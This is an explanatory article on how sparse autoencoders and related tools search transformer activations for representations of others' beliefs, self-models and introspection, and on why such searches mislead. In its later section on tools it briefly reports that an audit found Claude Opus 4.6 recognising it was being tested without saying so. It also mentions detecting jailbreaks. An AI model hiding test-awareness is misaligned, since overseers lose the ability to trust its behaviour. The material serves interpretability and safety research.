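# Finding social-reasoning structure in transformer residual streams with sparse autoencoders

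## Social reasoning and the residual stream: the background

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. As it reads a text and predicts what comes next, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Some of these carry information about the people in the text, who said what in a conversation, and occasionally the model's own processing. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, look for this information in the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary.

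As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used an SAE to isolate a separate, validated "social" part of the residual stream. Many of the strongest findings come from other methods, so it matters which method produced each result.

### Three targets

Co-agent prediction means representing what another agent believes, wants or will do next. The standard example comes from developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, she will look in the basket, because she left it there and didn't see Anne move it. A language model that answers "basket" may have represented Sally's belief, or it may have learned a simpler pattern that yields the same word.

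A self-model is the information a model holds about itself, including which role or text is its own. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that assign each turn to the user, the system (usually the operator's instructions) or the assistant, which is the model's own role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical messages in each of the three roles and asked the model who had written them. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Because the messages were identical, the difference had to come from the role. The test measures whether a model treats a text as its own, regardless of who actually wrote it. Only seven of the 25 models tested did so reliably.

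Reflection is processing that is about the model's own internal states or earlier output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to its activations in a different conversation. Lindsey had told the model that a "thought" might be injected. The model immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written any text from which it could have inferred the injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this only about 20% of the time, even with the injection at a suitable layer and strength, but there were no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

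Naming the injected concept is the less surprising part of that result, because adding a "bread" vector late in a network makes the word "bread" more likely without any reflection. To notice that something is off, a model has to register that its internal state does not fit the context. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that noticing and naming rely on largely distinct mechanisms at different depths of the network.

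### Tokens, layers and a running sum

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a starting vector for each token and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

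Attention heads move information between positions. At the end of the Sally story, a head can draw on the vectors at earlier words, such as those describing her departure, and write some version of what they hold into the vector at the current position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It responds to patterns in the vector it finds there and adds a vector of its own. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, a layer does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

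$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The equations leave out a rescaling step before each part reads the vector. Both parts add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have written so far. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

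*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers use. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes to it persists until another deletes it. An early head could therefore record that Sally was out of the room, and an MLP thirty layers later could still use that information.

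According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer it has become a prediction of the next token. Information such as a character's belief should therefore be easiest to find somewhere between those layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet for their SAEs partly because they expected abstract features there.

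### How a direction carries a property

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Multiplying each number in the vector by the matching number in the arrow and adding up the results gives the dot product, which is how far the vector extends along the arrow.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the stream is (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) means "this character has not seen the move". Their dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If a layer then adds two units of that direction, the stream becomes (4.2, 2.6) and the dot product rises by two, to 4.6. A later layer that reads along the same direction picks up this change, while one that reads along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gets 1.8 both before and after.

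In Li and colleagues' description of the self-model, the vectors for a model's own message contain an extra offset $u$. This offset changes the result of a later computation that reads along a direction $w$ by about $w \cdot u$, which is close to zero if the two are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore carry the offset without using it to answer a question. Six of their 25 models fit this description, with activations that set the assistant's message apart even though the models did not recognise it as theirs when asked.

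The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. It is a working assumption. The additive stream does not guarantee it, because the layers that read from the stream apply nonlinear functions to what they read, so doubling what a layer writes need not double the effect on the answer. There are also known exceptions to the hypothesis. For example, Macar and colleagues found that no single direction accounts for a model's ability to notice an injected vector.

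Models also seem to have many more features, meaning properties the model itself represents, than their residual streams have dimensions. This is possible because most features are absent most of the time. A story about Sally's marble is unlikely to also involve tax law or the Golden Gate Bridge, so the directions for those subjects can overlap slightly with the ones used for the story, and the faint false readings that result do little harm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this arrangement superposition and the false readings interference. The direction for Sally's belief will therefore be unlabelled and will not line up with a single coordinate. SAEs are meant to recover such directions without researchers knowing beforehand what they represent. Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, gives one candidate direction, which may or may not match a feature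 of the model. An alternative is to use the network's own units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do.

### Probes, patching and steering

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To build one for Sally's belief, a researcher collects activations from many stories, some where she sees the move and some where she doesn't, and fits a direction whose dot product with the activations separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain something that tracks the difference. That might be her belief, or only the presence of the word "left" in one group of stories. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses this information.

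Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether Sally watches Anne move the marble or is outside, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "basket" to "box", it depends on something in that activation.

Copying a whole vector also copies much other information, so some researchers patch only along chosen directions. Li and colleagues took messages from the assistant's turn and changed their values along eight directions per layer to those the same text has as a user's message, leaving everything else unchanged. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in all seven model configurations they edited. Patching along eight random directions per layer had a much smaller effect.

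In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. The direction often comes from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in the property of interest, as in Lindsey's all-capitals experiment. Steering can show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because strong steering may trigger processes that ordinary text never would. In ablation, the complementary test, the researcher removes a component and observes what stops working.

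### False beliefs and false photographs

All these methods need pairs of prompts that differ in the right way, and for beliefs the pairs come from psychology. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the false-belief task in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the story of Sally and Anne. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why the belief has to be false. If Anne had not moved Sally's marble out of the basket, Sally's belief would be true, and an observer could predict where she would look from the marble's location alone.

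Young children tend to answer questions about someone else's false belief with what they themselves know to be true. For her doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, Zaitchik-Samet (1989) showed thirty preschoolers puppet skits in which Big Bird hides some cookies while Cookie Monster is watching television. When asked where Cookie Monster thinks the cookies are, the youngest group, all under three years and eight months, scored 20%, children of about four scored 80%, and the oldest group scored 100%. Every child knew where the cookies really were, and every wrong answer to the belief question gave that location.

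Those errors could mean that three-year-olds do not understand minds, or that they have trouble with any representation that no longer matches the world. Zaitchik-Samet devised the false-photograph task to find out which. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child says where it is in the picture. The task has the same structure as the Sally story, except that a picture is out of date instead of a belief. Young children found photographs no easier than beliefs, so difficulty understanding minds cannot alone explain their failures. Bloom and German report that older autistic children pass the photograph task but still fail the standard false-belief task, which does point to a specific difficulty with beliefs.

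However, two tasks can be equally difficult without sharing a mechanism. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998) gave three- and four-year-olds matched versions of both tasks. The average scores were again similar, but children's results on one task did not correlate substantially with their results on the other. Likewise, equal accuracy on both tasks would not be enough to show that a language model uses the same mechanism for each.

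Brain researchers adopted the contrast. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, lists 15 imaging studies that compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015) explain a weakness of this control in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*. An old photograph of an ice cream van by the pond is not false, because it correctly shows where the van was. Julia, who thinks the van is still there after it has moved to the town hall, is wrong about where it is now.

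A signpost that still points to the lake after the van has left is a closer match to a false belief than a photograph is. The sign is wrong about the present, but nobody's belief is involved. In two imaging studies, part of the right parietal lobe responded to such signs much as it did to photographs, while the corresponding region on the left responded to them as it did to beliefs. If the studies had compared beliefs only with photographs, the left region would have seemed specific to beliefs. An SAE latent that is active for Sally's false belief but inactive for photographs could mislead in the same way, and signpost stories would help to reveal this.

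We can conclude even less from a language model's correct answers, because the classic stories and countless retellings are probably in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann review the dispute. One study used forty newly written false-belief tasks to avoid memorisation and found that GPT-4 performed about as well as six-year-olds. Another made a mislabelled bag in a story transparent, which removes the false belief, and GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the change. Later work traced many errors of that kind to a poor grasp of what transparency implies, and stating the implication explicitly corrected many of them. Those models are now old, but even a perfect score from a newer one would not show how it reached its answers, which is why its internals need to be examined.

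### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about a model's internals is that a probe can decode some piece of information from them, such as Sally's belief from the residual stream. The probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information. The words of the story already determine what Sally believes, so we should expect some trace of her belief in the activations.

Showing that a particular latent represents Sally's belief requires more evidence. Templeton and colleagues look for the concept to be reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and for changes to the latent's activation to change the model's behaviour in a relevant way. They found it harder to measure whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A latent for Sally's mistaken belief should activate across many wordings and characters, but stay inactive when she has watched the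 move or when only a photograph or a signpost is out of date. Suppressing it should shift the model's answer from the basket towards the box.

The strongest claim is that reasoning about beliefs depends on a separable set of directions. Removing those directions should then impair reasoning about beliefs but spare other abilities, including reasoning about photographs. That result could also occur if beliefs are simply harder to reason about and so more easily disrupted. The best way to rule this out is a double dissociation, in which removing a different set of directions impairs reasoning about photographs but spares reasoning about beliefs. The autistic children show half of this pattern, since they fail on beliefs but not on photographs. The other half would require people who understand beliefs but fail on photographs.

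Models do use narrow channels in the residual stream for other tasks. *Talking Heads* describes models writing features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. The edits by Li and colleagues partly support the strongest claim about the self-model. After the swap that removed recognition, accuracy on questions about a message's content and on simple arithmetic stayed at or above 93% in every configuration. But they found their directions by comparing matched prompts, without an SAE, and a double dissociation would also require an edit that impairs arithmetic while sparing recognition.

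## How a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts

Comparing matched prompts, as Li and colleagues did, works only for a property that researchers have already chosen to look for. Researchers can train an SAE without choosing a property first, using a model's activations from a large body of text, often hundreds of millions of tokens. If training goes well, one of the SAE's latents might be active whenever a character holds a false belief, even in kinds of stories that nobody thought to write when training a probe.

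### Encoding and decoding

An SAE takes in one activation $x$, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. It first subtracts a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which acts as a baseline for all activations. The encoder then computes a reading for every latent, and an activation function $\sigma$ sets most of those readings to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's decoder direction, adds up the results and puts the bias back:

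$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which reads from the activation, and one column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction. Some SAEs skip the first subtraction because the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ can make up for it.

The last step, comparing the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ with the original, happens during training. Templeton and colleagues adjusted the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

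$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the length of the decoder column, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every column to match.

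The largest of the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 34 million latents, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose again that the direction (0.6, 0.8) means "this character has not seen the move", and call it $d_2$. Let $d_1$ = (1, 0) mean "this character is out of the room". An activation with two units of the first and one unit of the second is

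$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction gives 2.6 and 2.2 instead of the original amounts, 2 and 1. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so each result also includes 0.6 times the amount of the other feature. If the character had left the room but seen the move, the activation would be (2, 0), and its dot product with $d_2$ would still be 1.2 instead of 0.

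The encoder therefore has to use different directions from the decoder. Here it can use (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to $d_2$, and (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to $d_1$. Their dot products with the activation (2.6, 0.8) are 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the decoder rebuilds it exactly.

This works perfectly only because there are no more directions than dimensions. A third direction in the same plane would need a reader perpendicular to both $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the only such vector in that plane is zero. SAEs commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension, so some false readings are unavoidable. The encoder's bias and activation function can remove the small ones. For instance, a bias of −0.5 turns a false reading of 0.3 into −0.2, which the activation function sets to zero.

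### Keeping few latents active

The original method combines the L1 penalty with an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The penalty discourages unnecessary latents, but it also shrinks the values of necessary ones. In the example above, with $\lambda$ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the latents have the values 1.875 and 0.875. The SAE then rebuilds (2.4, 0.7) instead of (2.6, 0.8), because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added error.

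TopK avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest readings for each activation and setting the others to zero, with no L1 penalty. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a batch of activations, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that it learns in training:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

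If three latents have readings of 2, 1 and 0.3, ReLU keeps all three, while TopK with $k$ = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keep only the first two, at full size. If the third reading rises to 0.8, TopK still drops it but JumpReLU keeps it. The training penalty for JumpReLU depends on how many latents are active, regardless of how strongly they activate.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction task and can use any of these activation functions. Nested groups of latents, for example the first thousand, the first four thousand and the whole dictionary, must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This pushes the early latents towards broad features and leaves details to later ones. The design is partly a response to absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a more general latent's cases. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 13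 variants, six that change the architecture and seven that change the training strategy.

Large dictionaries waste capacity on dead latents, which are almost never active. In SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, the share of dead latents rose from about 2% with one million latents to 65% with 34 million. One remedy is an extra loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

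### What one layer and one token leave out

A standard SAE has information about other tokens and layers only if attention heads and MLPs have already written it into the vector the SAE receives. This seriously limits which social variables it can find. Sally's false belief follows from her leaving and the marble being moved, and a model might not combine these two events until it reaches the question about where she will look. In that case, an SAE applied earlier in the story could find her absence but not her belief.

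Features may also be spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Working on the residual stream helps because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. But an SAE in the middle of the model will miss any part of a feature that comes from a later layer.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Since the stream preserves information, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active afterwards. For any one token, however, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The variance in the layer at which a latent was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within a single token. Latents tended to be active at more layers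 in larger models. If a latent for false beliefs behaves this way, a researcher who looks at only one layer could find it in one story and miss it in the next.

Multi-layer SAEs still process one vector at a time. A crosscoder takes the vectors from several layers together and reconstructs all of them from a shared set of latents. Each latent can have a different decoder direction at each layer, which suits features that several layers build up jointly.

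An SAE describes what is in an activation but doesn't explain how the model computed it. To help explain the computation, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a small number of active latents, which makes it a readable substitute for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed this approach in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because SAE features typically combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing them through an MLP produces unmanageably large circuits. Transcoders don't explain what attention heads do, though, and attention heads are the parts of the model that combine information about Sally's departure with information about the marble being moved.

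Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced turn-averaged SAEs, which work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation instead of single tokens. They could suit lasting properties, such as who is speaking, better than a belief that changes halfway through a sentence. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

If an SAE in the earlier two-dimensional example learns the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second is wrong, because the model's feature is (0.6, 0.8). The SAE still reconstructs (2.6, 0.8) perfectly, using 2.6 units of the first latent and 0.8 of the second. It can do the same for any mixture of the two features, so with TopK and $k$ = 2 the training loss is zero.

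A researcher who read the wrong latent's most strongly activating stories would still label it correctly, because it is active exactly when the character has not seen the move. But removing it leaves (2.6, 0), whereas removing the true feature would have left (2, 0). The extra 0.6 comes from the feature for not having seen the move, but it would look like more evidence that the character is out of the room.

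Researchers can check for such errors directly only when they know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among its latents.

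In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A feature for one character's outdated belief about an object is probably rare in ordinary text, so an SAE could easily miss it.

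Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar pattern. In their theory, an SAE recovers the most prevalent features first and reaches rarer ones as its dictionary grows. Larger SAEs should therefore keep many of the features found by smaller ones, and they did for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert text into vectors. Scaling up may therefore help, but the dictionaries might need to be far larger. Templeton and colleagues thought that even 34 million latents were probably orders of magnitude too few to capture all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

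Real features are also correlated in ways that random directions are not. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features, and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features without learning the features themselves.

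A small language model with known parts makes it possible to test SAEs on real text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure SAEs assume. The neurons are also fairly easy to understand. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 of them were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's confidence in "eat", and forcing one that represents hunger to a strongly negative value sharply reduced that confidence.

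The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They matched each true vector with the nearest learned direction and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Method | Normalised reconstruction error | Mean cosine similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
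| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

A similarity of 0.465 is an angle of about 62 degrees, so the typical SAE direction was far from the true one despite the small reconstruction error. The transcoder did better, with an angle of about 45 degrees, probably because it had to predict the MLP's output from its input, while the SAE only had to reconstruct the output. The ranking held for other sparsity levels and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. The test used a tiny model and covered only one MLP's output, where the true parts are neurons. Nobody knows the true parts of a large model's residual stream, which also contains the attention heads' outputs.

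For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines instead. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with versions in which they had restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had random decoder directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The main results were close:

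| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a short description of a latent, can predict which texts activate it. Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a text's topic, and random guessing scores 0.50. In causal editing, the researchers change latents so that, for example, the model says Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

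The soft-frozen version was the closest match in reconstruction, interpretability and editing. It is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 units long. With completely fixed decoder directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training clearly has an effect, but the usual scores barely reflect how much of the decoder it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

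The probing result matters most when searching for social latents. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Someone who finds a latent that separates Sally's false belief from a true belief should therefore run the same search on a frozen SAE. If that search finds an equally good latent, the original latent is weak evidence that the SAE has found a feature of the model.

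### SAEs at the end of 2026

Few researchers outside the large laboratories train SAEs for every layer of a model, because they can download existing ones. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Llama Scope provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers can search every layer for a social latent with these collections, but the training text limits which latents the SAEs can contain. Google DeepMind trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. SAEs trained this way could easily lack latents that distinguish a model's own words from a user's.

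Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across this problem in 2025 when they tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on real chats closed only about half of the gap.

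Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. Some of the relevant information must have been in the reconstruction error. The same could be true of beliefs, so removing every belief-related latent could leave part of the belief behind. As they point out, the results don't show why SAEs fell short. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

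The SAEs helped the team notice misleading patterns in its datasets, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. By December 2025 it had moved from reverse-engineering models to pragmatic interpretability, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment.

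Anthropic has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

Some of Anthropic's newer tools don't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. This is close to the social and self-related information we are looking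 for, and a sentence can express relations, such as who believes what about whom, that a list of active latents leaves implicit. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions, just as it doesn't guarantee correct latents, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic also uses the Jacobian lens, a linear map that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released an improved version in October.

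Other researchers have gone back to studying the model's own neurons, which requires no second network. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the evidence that neurons are too mixed to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Part 2, they report that using neurons to steer models works about as well as using trained methods, but that using them to detect harmful text usually works less well than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

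Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so these vectors already form a dictionary of directions that the model certainly uses. The dictionary is incomplete because it leaves out what the attention heads write. For example, if a head copies the fact that Sally was absent to the position where the model answers, the neurons at that position need not represent that fact.

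## Choosing candidate features and ruling out look-alikes

SAEs and a model's own neurons both give researchers thousands of unlabeled directions at each layer. To find directions that might track beliefs, researchers compare activations on two sets of texts that differ in the property they care about. This almost always produces candidates, but it is hard to tell whether a candidate responds to the property itself or to something that accompanies it in the texts.

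### Building matched prompts

Like a probe, a latent can separate two sets of stories just because a word such as "leaves" appears in only one of them. It is better to use the same words in both. One story could read "Anna leaves and Ben stays. Carl moves the keys from the drawer to the box", and the other could exchange Anna and Ben. Each story then has two possible endings:

| Who leaves | Ending | Expected answer | Belief |
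|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Anna thinks the keys are in the" | drawer | false |
| Anna | "Ben thinks the keys are in the" | box | true |
| Ben | "Anna thinks the keys are in the" | box | true |
| Ben | "Ben thinks the keys are in the" | drawer | false |

A latent that responds only to who left, or only to the name in the ending, has the same average activation for false and true beliefs. To separate the two kinds of belief, a latent has to combine who left with the name in the ending. But the answer to every false-belief prompt is "drawer", so a latent that merely makes that word more likely would also pass this test. Carl should therefore move the keys from the box to the drawer in half of the stories.

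The set also needs stories about outdated signs or photographs, because *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success on false-belief stories to processes that are not specific to reasoning about minds.

Linguists already have large collections of matched sentences. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) used one of these, BLiMP, which covers 13 grammatical phenomena and pairs each acceptable sentence with a minimally different unacceptable one. The study applied SAEs to five models and reserved 20% of the pairs for testing.

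### Ranking the latents

The researcher runs the model on every prompt and reduces each latent's activations to one number per prompt. The maximum over all tokens picks up a latent that is active only once, while the mean favours latents that are active throughout. A common way to rank latents is by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

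$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{false}} - \bar a_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If a latent averages 3 on false-belief prompts and 1 on true-belief prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, then $d$ = 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For a property that comes in degrees, researchers can use a correlation instead.

With so many latents, some will rank highly by luck. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and each is equally likely to be higher on either member of a pair. After ten pairs, about 32 latents will be higher on the false-belief version in every pair. Ten new pairs would probably eliminate all of them, so candidates need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

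*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) shows the limits of a search without this step. Its author used 85 philosophical prompts to search 16,384 latents, then showed the results on the same prompts. One latent was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on nothing else, which could easily be due to a few shared words. The author therefore treats such latents as candidates for further study.

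Stricter filters remove most candidates. *SLAM* (2026) started with 51,078 candidate features from Gemma-2-2B's SAEs for 104 linguistic phenomena. The first filter kept features that had an effect in the expected direction on at least 80% of test prompts, and the second used a score that combined the size, purity and consistency of the effect. About 4% of the candidates passed both filters.

Testing a latent on new prompts helps rule out a chance match, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that the new prompts share with the old ones. If "drawer" is always the false-belief answer, a latent that responds to the word "drawer" will still pass when only the characters' names change. The test prompts should therefore also differ in wording and plot.

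### A latent labelled "theory of mind"

Researchers usually read the labels of the top-ranked latents next. Neuronpedia, an online library of SAE latents, lists a latent labelled "theory of mind" in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is one of 131,072 latents in an SAE for the residual stream at layer 7. Judging by its label, it seems to be what a search for social features should find.

Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated the label using a method called np_max-act. According to *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a LessWrong post, such methods look for a common theme in the texts that activate a latent most strongly. The label therefore suggests that those texts relate to theory of mind, but they could equally be stories about mistaken characters or psychology articles that use the phrase. A latent for the academic topic could stay inactive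 throughout the story of Sally and Anne, which never mentions it.

The latent is active on 0.162% of tokens, or about one in 620. The phrase "theory of mind" must be far rarer in ordinary text, so something else probably causes most of the activations. The strongest examples may not show what it is.

Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose scores the decoder direction raises most when applied directly to the output. They include "Wishlist", "Bols" and ".notification", which have no obvious connection to minds. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the latent is at layer 7 of a 32-layer model and later layers can greatly change its effect on the output. But nothing in the listing shows that the latent affects how the model reasons about anyone's beliefs.

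According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, such labels also often miss a latent's effect on the next token, because most methods focus on the token where the latent is most active. For example, a model labelled one unit "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activation was always "8". A newer method also considers the following tokens, but Neuronpedia says its context is 24 tokens around the strongest activation, which could easily leave out the sentence in which Anna leaves.

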